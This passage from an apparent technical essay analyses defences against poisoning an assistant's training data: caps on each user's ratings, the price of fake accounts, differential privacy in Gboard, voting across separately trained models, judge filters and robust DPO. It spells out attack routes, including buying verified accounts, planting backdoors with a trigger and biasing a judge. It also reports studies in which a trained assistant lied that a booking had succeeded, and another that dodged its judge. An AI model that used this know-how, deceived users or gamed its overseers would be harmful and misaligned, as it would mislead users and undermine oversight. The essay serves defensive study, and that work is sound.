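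The last of the three is a golden set of known attacks and normal messages, which the new filter must classify accurately before launch. Like RONI, the golden set measures harm on labeled examples, so it also misses harm to messages unlike any in the set, such as the competitor's bid. But it tests the filter after it has learned from all the new data, so it can reveal the combined effect of thousands of reports that would each pass RONI. A golden set is harder to write for a language model, because most questions have many acceptable answers.

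### The price of getting past a cap

A per-user cap makes the attacker pay for accounts. If an attack needs *P* poisoned items and the cap allows *c* items per account, the attacker needs

*N* = *P*/*c* accounts, rounded up.

If each account costs *a*, *N* accounts cost *N* × *a*. Attack A's 250 ratings require 50 accounts with a cap of five ratings per account, and 250 accounts with a cap of one.

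Attackers have long been willing to acquire many accounts. Taylor and colleagues reported that spammers created thousands of accounts automatically and outsourced the CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups) to people. Bursztein observes that limits on how often each account or IP address can act encourage attackers to create fake accounts and use hijacked computers. He considers the widespread use of such limits a major reason for the growth of black markets for accounts and IP addresses.

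Many platforms require a new user to enter a code sent to a phone number, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell this verification cheaply. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), a verification cost $0.10 on average for X or Instagram and $0.12 for Amazon. Across platforms, the average was $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID. The researchers behind these figures run the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), whose *Methodology* gives a typical price of around 50 cents and lists OpenAI among the platforms for which vendors sell verifications.

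Stolen accounts with a history cost much more. Help Net Security's *Stolen Meta and Google ad accounts are worth more than the money* (2026) gives a range of about $15 to $340 for accounts that businesses use to manage advertising on Meta's platforms. These are not chat accounts, but they indicate what attackers will pay for an account that already looks trustworthy. At these prices, the accounts for attack A would cost:

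| Price per account | Cap of five ratings (50 accounts) | Cap of one rating (250 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10, average verification for X or Instagram | $5 | $25 |
| $0.50, typical verification | $25 | $125 |
| $4.93, average verification in Japan | $246.50 | $1,232.50 |
| $15, cheapest stolen Meta business account | $750 | $3,750 |
| $340, most expensive stolen Meta business account | $17,000 | $85,000 |

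The first three rows understate the real cost. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's verifications worked only 21% of the time, while another's worked over 90%. If a buyer pays for every attempt, a 21% success rate turns a price of $0.26 into about $1.24 per working account. The attacker also has to disguise where the accounts connect from and use each one convincingly for a while. Even at several times the listed price, a company that wants an assistant to favor its product could easily afford 250 new accounts.

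Tightening the cap soon stops helping, because it can't go below one item per account. After that, the operator has to make each account more expensive, for example by using ratings only from paying customers. If a subscription costs $20 a month, an attacker under a cap of five could subscribe with each of the 50 accounts for one month, at different times, and pay $1,000 in total. But the operator would learn nothing from users of the free version, who may have different needs.

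The calculation also assumes that the attacker has to buy the accounts. Bursztein describes how a group of users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to lower the ranking of CNN's app. A cap does little against a large group of volunteers using their own accounts. It also doesn't limit how far a single permitted item can move the model. That requires a mathematical limit on each user's influence.

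Attack B avoids the cap. All five statements enter the memory store through one employee's agent, so a cap on that employee's notes would count the wrong person's contributions. The company would have to count by the author of each document, but one attacker can write under several names.

### What a cap costs honest users

A cap discards data from the people who contribute most. At Gmail, few users check their spam folders for misfiled mail, so those who do may supply most of what the filter can learn about its mistakes. A strict cap would discard many of their reports. It could also slow the response to a new wave of phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or other private information). Taylor and colleagues say that phishing can change hourly and that a filter has to adapt quickly from relatively few examples. The first people to report a new wave might reach their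 cap while it is still spreading.

A cap can increase an attacker's share of the data. Of the 5,000 ratings on the kind of product that attack A promotes, 250 are poisoned. Suppose 100 enthusiasts submitted 30 of the honest ratings each, and 1,750 other users submitted one each. A cap of five ratings per user reduces the enthusiasts' contribution from 3,000 ratings to 500, but it removes none of the poisoned ratings, because each of the attacker's accounts submitted only five. The attacker's share doubles from 5% to 10%, and the operator loses more than half of its honest ratings.

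The operator in this example would do better with decreasing weights. If each user's *k*-th rating counts as 1/*k*, the enthusiasts' ratings have a combined weight of about 400 and the attacker's about 114, which is 5% of the total. But an attacker with 250 accounts that each submit one rating would have about 10%. A cap is therefore most useful against attackers with few accounts, since without any limit one account could submit thousands of ratings. The operator should check how many honest contributions the cap discards before making it stricter.

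The operator could give a higher cap to accounts with a long record of normal use. This would save many of the enthusiasts' ratings, but it would also make old accounts more valuable to attackers. Help Net Security reports that stolen advertising accounts with a longer history already cost two to four times as much as newer ones, because they pass checks that would stop a new account. Suppose a new chat account costs $0.50 and an old one $2, and the operator allows five ratings from a new account but 50 from an old one. Attack A would then need five old accounts, for $10, instead of 50 new ones, for $25. With a cap ten times as high, old accounts would have to cost at least ten times as much as new ones before the higher cap stopped making the attack cheaper.

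## A mathematical bound on each user's influence in a phone keyboard

When Google trains the language models in Gboard, its keyboard app for phones, it limits how much any one user's data can change them. These models suggest the next word, complete phrases and rank candidate words, and they learn from what people type. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes models with 2.4 to 6.4 million weights, far fewer than a chat assistant has.

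To protect privacy, Google limits how much any one phone can change the models, because a model can memorize a rare phrase from one person's messages and later suggest it to a stranger. The same limit applies to a phone whose owner types misleading text on purpose, so resistance to poisoning is a by-product. Xu and colleagues measured privacy and typing quality but did not measure resistance to poisoning.

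### How Gboard limits each phone

The models learn by federated learning, in rounds. In the system that Xu and colleagues describe, a round works as follows:

1. The server sends the current model to at least 6,500 phones that are charging and have a suitable internet connection.
2. Each phone trains its copy on text typed on that phone. The update, Δ, is the list of changes to the weights.
3. The phone clips the update. If its length ‖Δ‖ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) exceeds a limit *C*, the phone shrinks the whole update to that length: Δ′ = Δ × min(1, *C*/‖Δ‖).
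4. The server adds up the clipped updates, adds random noise, divides by the number of phones and changes the model accordingly.
5. A timer keeps each phone out of training for a while, typically two to six days.

With clipping, an attacker gains nothing by multiplying an update by 100, and the timer limits how often the attacker can try again. When Google trained a next-word model for Spain over 1,900 rounds, no phone took part more than three times. Fifty phones could therefore supply at most 150 of roughly 12.4 million updates, or 0.0012%.

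The noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 7*C*. If one phone pushes the model in some direction, its push is at most a seventh of the typical noise in that direction, so the noise can hide it. But if 50 phones push the same way in the same round, their combined push can be seven times the typical noise, which is too large for the noise to hide.

This design has a gap as a defense against poisoning because the clipping and the timer both run on the phone, where an attacker with modified software could skip them. Xu and colleagues state their privacy guarantee only for "well-behaved" phones, and point out that a misbehaving phone does not weaken the privacy of the others. That is enough for privacy, but a defense against poisoning has to limit what a misbehaving phone can do. The server could clip each update again, unless it uses secure aggregation, a form of encryption that reveals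 only the sum of the updates. Google used secure aggregation for two of the models.

### The guarantee for one phone

Differential privacy is a guarantee about two training runs that are identical except that one leaves out a single phone's contribution. Let *M* be the training procedure, *D* and *D*′ the two sets of data, and *A* any set of possible resulting models, such as all models that suggest a certain brand after "I want to buy". The guarantee is

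P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *A*] ≤ *e*^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *A*] + δ

The bound holds whichever run includes the phone. Smaller ε and δ mean a stronger guarantee. Google sets δ to 10⁻¹⁰, which is negligible here. With ε = 1, one phone can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 2.7. If the model would have suggested the brand with a probability of 1 in 1,000 without the attacker's phone, the phone can raise that to at most about 2.7 in 1,000.

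The 2023 models had ε values from 4.49 to 13.69. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, reported more than 30 models, the best of which, for Portuguese in Brazil, reached 0.994. To reach that value, Google used over 12,000 phones per round and let each phone take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. The weakest value, 13.69, belonged to a model for Portugal, where Google estimated that only 830,000 phones were available, so each phone had to take part more often. For this reason, speakers of smaller languages tend to get weaker guarantees.

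*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, every Gboard production model trained on user data had a differential privacy guarantee. Google has since put a new training system into production, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Phones now encrypt the training data itself and upload it to a server, which trains the model inside trusted execution environments. This sealed hardware keeps the operator from reading the data and lets outsiders check which programs may process it.

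Daly and colleagues measure privacy with a different quantity, ρ, which was 0.215 for a new English model and 0.641 for the production model it was compared with. Judging by the pairs of values that Xu and colleagues published, these correspond to ε values of about 4 and 7.5. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the new model did about as well on measures such as typing speed.

The new system also closes part of the gap described above, although Daly and colleagues don't present it as a defense against poisoning. An attacker can still upload false text, but a phone with modified software can't skip the clipping, because the sealed hardware runs the whole training loop. The old system was more likely to select phones that were often available, so an attacker could have gained turns by leaving phones on a charger. The new one collects the uploads first and then gives each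 an equal number of turns.

So far, Google has used the new system only for models of up to 10 million weights. For the larger model behind Gboard's proofreading feature, Xu and Zhang describe an indirect method, in which a small, privately trained model helps determine how much each synthetic example counts in training.

### The guarantee for 50 phones

An attacker with *k* phones gets a weaker limit. Imagine removing the attacker's phones from the training data one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to *e*^ε, so all *k* removals together can change it by up to

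*e*^ε × *e*^ε × … × *e*^ε = *e*^(*k*ε)

The δ term grows too, but it stays negligible wherever the table below gives a percentage. The table shows how far an attacker could raise the probability of an outcome that would otherwise have a 0.1% chance. "No limit" means the formula gives more than 100%.

| Value of ε | 1 phone | 5 phones | 50 phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.69 (weakest published for Gboard) | no limit | no limit | no limit |
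| 4.49 (best of the 2023 models) | 8.9% | no limit | no limit |
| 0.994 (best published in 2024) | 0.27% | 14% | no limit |
| 0.05 (hypothetical) | 0.11% | 0.13% | 1.2% |

With ε = 1 and 50 phones, the factor is *e*⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large to be a useful limit. With ε = 0.05, it is *e*^2.5, or about 12. That would meaningfully restrict attack A if the operator trained on its ratings in this way and counted each account as one user.

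But reaching 0.05 would take many more users, because going from 1 to 0.05 requires roughly 20 times as much noise. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that a model stays about as good if the number of phones per round grows in proportion to the noise. The Brazilian model would then need 240,000 phones per round instead of 12,000. If each phone took part twice over 2,000 rounds, training would require 240 million phones. The largest population that Xu and colleagues estimated was 16.6 million.

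The formula gives a worst case, so an attack with 50 phones could still fail even though the result is "no limit". But the operator can't rule out the attack mathematically and has to rely on experiments.

### Voting among separately trained models

Another method, partition aggregation, gives a useful guarantee against many more accounts. The operator permanently assigns each account to one of, say, 1,000 groups and trains a separate model on each group's data. The models then vote on the answer to each question. An account can affect only its own group's model, so it can change at most one vote, however extreme its data.

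Suppose the vote is 700 to 300. Each vote an attacker switches narrows the gap of 400 by two, because the leading answer loses one vote and the other gains one. With 199 accounts, each in a different group, the attacker could bring the vote to 501 to 499 at most. Forcing a tie takes 200 accounts. In general, an answer with *a* votes is safe from an attacker with fewer than (*a* − *b*)/2 accounts, where *b* is the number of votes for the runner-up. Attack A's 50 accounts could bring the vote only to 650 to 350.

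Close votes get much less protection. At 520 to 480, 20 accounts are enough for a tie. Attack A is likely to involve a close vote because it targets a choice between two acceptable answers. Splitting the data also makes each model worse. Each of the 1,000 models gets only about five of the 5,000 ratings on the attacker's kind of product, so its vote on that subject will be little better than a guess. Honest users with rare needs lose the most, because 999 of the models may have had no examples of their problem in their training data.

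Voting suits classifiers, which choose from a short list of answers, and it could also suit a keyboard that picks one next word. But if 1,000 chat models each write a paragraph, the paragraphs will probably all be different, and none will have a majority. The models could instead vote on each word, with every model continuing from the words already chosen. The guarantee for the whole paragraph would then be only as strong as its closest vote, and many votes would be close because several words would fit. Running 1,000 large models for every word would also take a lot of computation.

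Some of an agent's decisions are simple enough to put to a vote. In attack B, the agent decides whether to skip a check on an invoice. A company could divide the agent's notes into 20 groups by source and have the agent decide 20 times, each time with one group of notes. Five planted notes could change at most five of the 20 decisions. However, the vote would also overrule an honest note about a real exception if no other note recorded it.

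### Tests against planted behaviors

Researchers have tested clipping and noise mainly against backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model while its general performance stays normal. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) found that a backdoor survived both measures if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a single round. Stricter clipping and more noise stopped the backdoor, but they also made the model much worse at its main task.

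Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, were more optimistic. They trained a model to read handwritten digits from 3,383 people, while an attacker tried to make it read certain people's sevens as ones. One of the 30 participants in every round was malicious. Clipping updates to a maximum length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it alone, but adding a little noise helped. The attack also became less effective when the attacker controlled less than 1% of users. In a population of 4.2 million phones, like Spain's, 1% would be about 42,000.

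Attack A is far below that level, but the result is only partly reassuring. Honest participants in the experiment had correctly labeled examples of the targeted sevens, which helped undo the damage. Sun and colleagues also describe a backdoor that makes a keyboard suggest a particular restaurant after "my favorite restaurant is". Few honest users may type that phrase, and those who do will name many different restaurants, so their updates would only weakly oppose the attacker's. Sun and colleagues warn that an attacker who can take part in several rounds may have better strategies than the ones they tested.

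Clipping was indeed less effective in later tests on text. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping reduced the success rate of a backdoor in an image classifier from 90% to 26%. In a model trained on Reddit comments, three backdoors still succeeded 60% to 70% of the time after clipping, and adding noise lowered two of these rates only to 57% and 55%. Attackers have also designed backdoors that need only small updates. Clipping affected one of these, *FTA* (2023), less than it affected earlier attacks.

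Noise can even help an attacker. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, studied federated learning in which every participant adds noise to its own update before sending it. They combined this noise with six defenses, most of which look for suspicious updates. The noise made honest updates so irregular that the defenses had trouble recognizing malicious ones. An attack designed to exploit this succeeded 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% and 51.9% for two simpler attacks. All the countermeasures that Li and colleagues tried substantially reduced accuracy or privacy.

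These figures don't carry over directly to Gboard. A fifth of the participants in the main experiments were malicious, which would mean 1,300 phones in a round of 6,500. When only two of the 30 participants in a round were malicious, two of the six defenses still often worked. Gboard also adds its noise after combining the updates, so the noise doesn't disguise individual updates. But an operator planning to combine privacy noise with an outlier filter should test them together, because the noise may disable the filter.

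### Attackers who adapt over time

Most mathematical guarantees against poisoning assume that the attacker prepares all the poisoned data before training starts. But an attacker who rates a deployed assistant can observe how it changes and adjust the next ratings. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) derives guarantees for this situation. It assumes that each new data point comes from the attacker with a fixed probability *q*, and that the attacker knows the model's entire history. The result is a certificate, a proven upper limit on the long-run average damage.

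The simplest case is a running mean. Suppose the attacker controls a fraction *q* of the data and every poisoned point must lie within *r* of the true mean. Even if the attacker adapts, the estimate settles on average no more than *qr* from the true mean. For an attacker with 5% of the data, that limit is 0.05*r*, close to the 0.053 that Kloft and Laskov found for their detector. Bose and colleagues also calculate how random noise in the updates affects the damage, so an operator can choose the amount of noise by weighing accuracy against the certificate.

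Bose and colleagues did the same for linear classifiers, where the operator can choose how strongly to penalize large weights. In tests with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, none of the attacks they tried did more damage than the certificate allowed. They also applied the method to a linear reward model, which predicts how people would rate an assistant's answer, and found that badly chosen training settings left it vulnerable. They leave deep neural networks, which include all chat assistants, to future work.

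### Accounts and people

Sybil accounts weaken all these limits because the limits count accounts, phones or shares of the data rather than people. The Gboard guarantee applies to each device. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker for someone who takes part with several devices, and suggest using the group formula in that case. The formula works for an honest user with two phones, but it gives no useful limit for an attacker with 50 phones at Gboard's values of ε.

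One reply is that the operator can at least use a guarantee to work out how many accounts an attacker needs. If overturning a vote takes 200 accounts and each account costs 50 cents, the attack costs at least $100, though that would deter few attackers.

The operator could instead treat all accounts that share a payment card or phone number as one user, and clip their combined update. If attack A's 50 accounts used ten cards between them, *k* would fall from 50 to 10 and, with ε = 0.2, the factor would fall from about 22,000 to about 7. But families share cards, so some honest people would lose influence. The operator would also have to link accounts to real identities, which works against the privacy the method was designed to protect.

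Hardware checks can make it more expensive for an attacker to add participants. Daly and colleagues mention OpenFL, an Intel system that uses sealed hardware on the participants' side to let the server check what code produced an update. An attacker would then be unable to simulate phones on a computer or skip the clipping, but could still buy real phones and type false text on them. A guarantee can also limit how long an attacker is active rather than how many accounts take part, since extra accounts don't give the attacker more time.

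## Ratings given to a chat assistant and the small number of bad ones that suffices

A chat assistant can learn from how people rate its answers. A rating seems like a weak tool for an attacker, because it only approves or rejects text that the model wrote. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user who could only rate answers could teach a model false facts or bad habits.

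### What ratings alone can teach a model

The attacker in the study can only write prompts and rate answers up or down. The prompts lead the model to sometimes give the answer the attacker wants and sometimes its usual answer, and the attacker rates the wanted one up. The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary ones from a public dataset and trained models with 7 billion weights on the mixture. They mostly used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes answers rated up more likely and answers rated down less likely.

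In the main tests, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training items. One lie concerned an animal that does not exist. The model preferred the false statement in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack and in 51% or 65% after it, depending on how closely the attacker's prompts resembled the test questions. The test questions didn't contain the attacker's instructions, so the effect had carried over to other prompts. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a golden set of general questions would probably have missed the attack.

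Fewer poisoned items were needed to make the model choose false financial headlines more often. It chose them 34% of the time before the attack, and 100 poisoned items were enough for a statistically significant increase. Even when mixed with 10,000 clean items, the poisoned items raised the figure to 73%.

### Weaker results in free text

These scores come from two-option questions, where guessing would give 50%. A model that picks the invented animal 51% of the time no longer rejects the claim, but its answers don't clearly favor the claim either.

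When the researchers asked open questions instead, the invented facts and false news mostly did not appear. In tests with up to 5,000 training items, of which the attacker supplied as many as 40%, the model answered from what it had learned before the attack. In a preliminary run with 10,000 items, half of them poisoned, 16% of the answers contained the false claim, but no real attacker could expect to supply half of a large company's ratings.

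In the insecure code test, by contrast, the model switched off a standard security check in 60% of its free-text programming answers with 200 poisoned items out of 2,000. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to overwrite what it knows. If so, attack A is more like the code test than the invented animal test, because it shifts the model between two acceptable answers it already gives.

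The training method also mattered. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. With DPO, the researchers measured an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions, relative to the model before training, and 5% in free text. They describe this as comparable to KTO, but it is far below the 51% and 65% in the same test. But DPO isn't safe in general. *DPOison-VL* (2026) used it to train a small model that handles images and text, with 8% of the data poisoned by specially crafted examples. On two of three tasks, the attack was strong after two passes through the data and stayed strong through five.

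Hillel and colleagues simulated the rating logs and tested no defense. Their attack repeats a few claims in very similar conversations, so a search for near-duplicates might well have found it. The study shows that ratings can change more than a model's tone, but not that anyone could get 100 such ratings past the gates of a commercial assistant.

### When the number matters more than the share

A larger study found the same pattern in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and planted a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a certain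 phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The researchers found the same thing when they trained finished models further on example answers. The success of an attack that made a model obey harmful requests after a trigger depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

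If the number of bad ratings decides whether an attack works, a gate that limits each source to a percentage of the data becomes weaker as the service grows. A limit of 0.1% allows a source 10 ratings in a batch of 10,000, but 1,000 in a batch of 1,000,000, which is ten times the number that had a measurable effect in *LLM Hypnosis*. In that case, the operator should limit each source to a fixed number of ratings instead.

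But an attack with 250 documents differs from one with 250 ratings in two ways. The attacker wrote each document in full, about 1,700 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, whereas a rating adds one judgment to text that the model produced. The document attack also relied on a trigger phrase that honest documents would almost never contain, so the model did not learn a different response to it from the clean data. Attack A has no trigger and is meant to change answers to ordinary questions, which honest users also ask and rate.

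Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviors. It also argues that poisoning somewhat favors the defender, because the attacker must choose the poisoned data before the defender inspects it and the model. That is less true of ratings on a deployed assistant, where the attacker can adapt between updates.

Other experiments support limits on the share. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained models to favor a particular country or person using short answers that looked unrelated to it. None of the 11 defenses they applied to the data reliably stopped this. Using 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples.

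### How honest ratings on the same subject dilute an attack

A simple calculation suggests how both patterns can arise. Imagine a model that learns, for each subject, only the proportion of ratings that favor one product. Let *m* be the number of honest ratings on the subject, half of which favor the product, and let *a* be the number of poisoned ratings, all of which favor it. The model learns the proportion

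*q* = (*m*/2 + *a*)/(*m* + *a*)

To raise *q* from 50% to 60%, the attacker needs *a* = *m*/4, or one poisoned rating for every four honest ones. If the subject has 400 honest ratings, 100 poisoned ones are enough, even if there are a million more honest ratings on other subjects. An experimenter who adds only unrelated clean data will therefore find that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned ratings, but adding honest ratings on the same subject will show that it depends on the poisoned share of that subject's ratings. In a real model, training on one subject also affects behavior on others, which could help or hinder the attacker.

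The clean items in *LLM Hypnosis* came from a general dataset, and Hillel and colleagues suspect that these items failed to cancel the attack because they were largely unrelated to it. A popular assistant gets many honest ratings on stock-market questions, but perhaps only a handful on a new company or a little-known software library. A limit on an attacker's share of the data therefore has to apply within each subject, as it did for the network detector.

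Theory gives some reason to think that attackers may need large poisoned sets, though less than it first appears. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated how many preference pairs an attacker must add to *n* honest ones to make a simple model behave almost exactly like a chosen target. For DPO, they constructed an attack whose size grows in proportion to *n*. This proves that a set of that size is enough, but a cleverer attack might need less. They also proved a minimum:

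poisoned pairs needed ≥ *D* − *n*

Here *D* grows with the distance between the target and the model's starting point. If *D* is 10,000 and there are 4,000 honest pairs, the attacker needs at least 6,000 pairs. With 1,000,000 honest pairs, the calculated minimum is negative, so it doesn't rule out an attack of any size.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) nevertheless cites this work as showing that the number of pairs an attacker needs grows linearly with the size of the dataset. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The paper's own result is that an attacker who reverses existing labels must reverse at least ‖*g*‖/(2β) of them, where *g* is the total pull of the honest data away from the attacker's target and β is a setting of the training method. Honest ratings that contradict the target increase *g*, while unrelated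 ratings add little, which agrees with the calculation above. Both papers analyze much simpler models than a chat assistant.

### The accounts needed for 100 ratings

Suppose that 100 poisoned ratings are enough on some neglected subject. The attacker needs 20 accounts if ratings are capped at five per account, or 100 if they are capped at one. Phone verification, at a typical price of 50 cents per account, would cost $10 or $50 in total. One-month subscriptions at $20 each would cost $400 or $2,000.

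The attacker also has to get the model to produce the answer they want before rating it. Hillel and colleagues tried their prompts on three models, including GPT-5, and got the wanted answer in 43% to 68% of attempts. At those rates, an attacker needs roughly 150 to 230 conversations to submit 100 useful ratings. Spread over 100 days, that is about two conversations a day across all the accounts, too few to stand out in the traffic of a large service.

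### Filters that use a judge model

Instead of counting ratings, an operator can have a second language model, called a judge, read each rated conversation and discard undeserved ratings. This helps even without attackers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised an answer that broke the model's safety rules. A cap would let that rating through, but a competent judge should reject it.

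In an early test of judges, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful answers, such as encouragement to take drugs. Even with no attacker and only 2% of users rewarding such answers, the assistant learned to recognize those users from cues in the conversation and gave harmful answers only to them. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy showed little change, much as ordinary tests failed to stop OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

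The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini, a small model of the time, veto harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cutoff, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The veto often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

In one test the assistant's booking tool failed, and users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the test was run with a judge screening the conversations, the assistant did not learn to lie but learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge did not recognize as a problem. Training favors whatever users rate highest among the conversations that the judge accepts, so it can push a model toward bad behavior that the judge misses. An attacker who knows roughly what the judge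 accepts could aim for such behavior.

Judges have become much stronger since 2024, and some later results are better. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studied a system in which several participants jointly train a model and some of them submit poisoned answers. A judge completely prevented two attacks that inserted unwanted text or code, but it failed against a denial-of-service attack. In a test on the text attack, the judge missed almost 86% of the poisoned answers when it had to decide immediately and only 3.75% when it reasoned first, so an operator can apparently gain a lot by letting the judge reason. However, these judges only had to decide whether a solution was correct and free of malicious content, which is easier than deciding whether a user's preference is sincere.

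Attackers can also target the judge. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an attack that biases the judge only by rewording its grading instructions. The bias spread to models trained on the judge's preferences. Ordinary users can't edit those instructions, but the operator has to protect them as carefully as the training data.

A filter that takes less compute uses the training process itself. It discards the items that are hardest for the model to learn, on the assumption that poisoned items are among them. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this against an attack that teaches a model to refuse certain requests. In a dataset of 10,000 items, 1% of them poisoned, discarding the hardest half removed 48% of the poisoned items, about as much as discarding half at random. Refusals are easy to learn, so the poisoned items weren't unusually hard.

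A judge would probably catch some of the attacks in *LLM Hypnosis* more easily than others, depending on their content. A current model should recognize that an animal is invented or that a security check has been disabled. It would have more trouble with false news about events after its training, unless it could search for reliable reports.

The judge has little basis for flagging the ratings in Attack A, because both answers are acceptable. The operator could discard every rating that disagrees with the judge's own choice of the better answer. But when two answers are equally good, that might discard half of the honest ratings as well, and the assistant would end up learning the judge's preferences instead of the users'. The same rule could also discard valuable corrections, when a user rightly rejects an answer and the judge makes the same mistake as the assistant.

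### Training that tolerates a budget of false labels

An operator who can't identify the false ratings can try to limit the damage they do during training. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) propose versions of DPO for an operator who assumes at most *K* of the *N* preference labels are false.

For each pair, DPO computes how much the model has shifted toward the preferred answer *w* and away from the rejected answer *l*, compared with a reference model:

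*z* = β × [log(π(*w*)/π_ref(*w*)) − log(π(*l*)/π_ref(*l*))]

π(*w*) is the probability that the model gives answer *w*, and π_ref(*w*) is the same probability for the reference model. Training reduces the loss −log σ(*z*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

In the paper's simple models, let *v* be the difference between the numerical features of the two answers. A correct label contributes β(σ(*z*) − 1)*v* to the gradient, the direction that training uses to adjust the weights, and a reversed label contributes βσ(*z*)*v*. The difference is β*v*, which does not depend on *z*. The operator can therefore calculate how much each label would change the gradient if it were false, *s* = β‖*v*‖, before training starts and without knowing which labels are false.

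The first method, Trim-*K*, discards the *K* pairs with the largest values of *s*. The second, Soft-Trim-*K*, keeps every pair but gives less weight to those near the top of the ranking. For attack A, *K* would be 250, so Trim-*K* would discard only 0.025% of a million ratings.

Yang and colleagues prove that, whichever *K* labels the attacker reverses, the gradient under Trim-*K* differs from that of ordinary training on clean data by at most

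(*K*δ + *S*)/*N* + *K*δ/(*N* − *K*)

where *S* is the sum of the *K* largest values of *s* and δ is the next largest value. Since *s* can't exceed 2β in these models, the limit for *K* = 250 and *N* = 1,000,000 is about 0.0015β.

In ordinary DPO, reversing *K* labels changes the average gradient by at most *S*/*N*, which is 0.0005β in the same example. The limit for Trim-*K* is always at least as large, because it also counts the harm of discarding good pairs. A sharper version of the theorem uses the actual harm of discarding them and can give a smaller limit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show which method works best in practice. In their experiments on three public datasets, trimming helped most when the attacker had reversed the labels with the largest possible effect.

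They also limit how far the trained weights can move, by dividing the limit on the gradient by μ. μ is small if the data provides little information about some direction in which the weights can change. The guarantee is therefore weak when some subjects have few ratings, which is where a few false ratings are most dangerous.

The guarantee covers reversed labels on a fixed set of conversations, but an attacker with accounts also chooses which conversations to add. Trimming also removes the pairs whose answers differ most, and honest ratings of those pairs are often the most informative. In attack A the two answers are nearly alike, so *s* is likely to be small and Trim-*K* would probably keep all 250 poisoned ratings.

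## Testing an updated model before release at Cursor and OpenAI

Even if the ratings in attack A pass every filter, testers can still examine the model after the operator trains it on those ratings. Cursor and OpenAI have both described how they test updated models before release and the faults that appeared despite those tests. Neither case involved an attacker, but the faults show how tests that report averages can miss a small shift spread over many conversations.

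### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Composer is the model that edits code for Cursor's users. Jackson and colleagues describe the cycle that updates it, which they call real-time reinforcement learning:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. It converts users' responses into reward signals.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the weights and updates them.
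4. It runs the new checkpoint through test suites, including one called CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor moves this fast partly to keep the data "on-policy", meaning the model it trains is the same model that produced the data. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. This is an obstacle to quarantining data before training. If Cursor held every interaction for a week and kept up its fastest pace, it would train on data from a checkpoint about 34 versions old.

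Cursor also ran A/B tests, which compare versions on live users. For Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These are averages over everyone in the test. If poisoning ruined one request in 1,000, the overall success rate would drop by at most 0.1 percentage points, and an improvement elsewhere could easily hide the drop.

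Cursor's post does not mention a cap on each user's influence, a filter for suspicious interactions, a quarantine period, human review of each checkpoint, or a comparison with checkpoints older than the previous one. It is a short engineering post about training, so Cursor may well use some of these gates without describing them.

### Two faults in Composer's rewards

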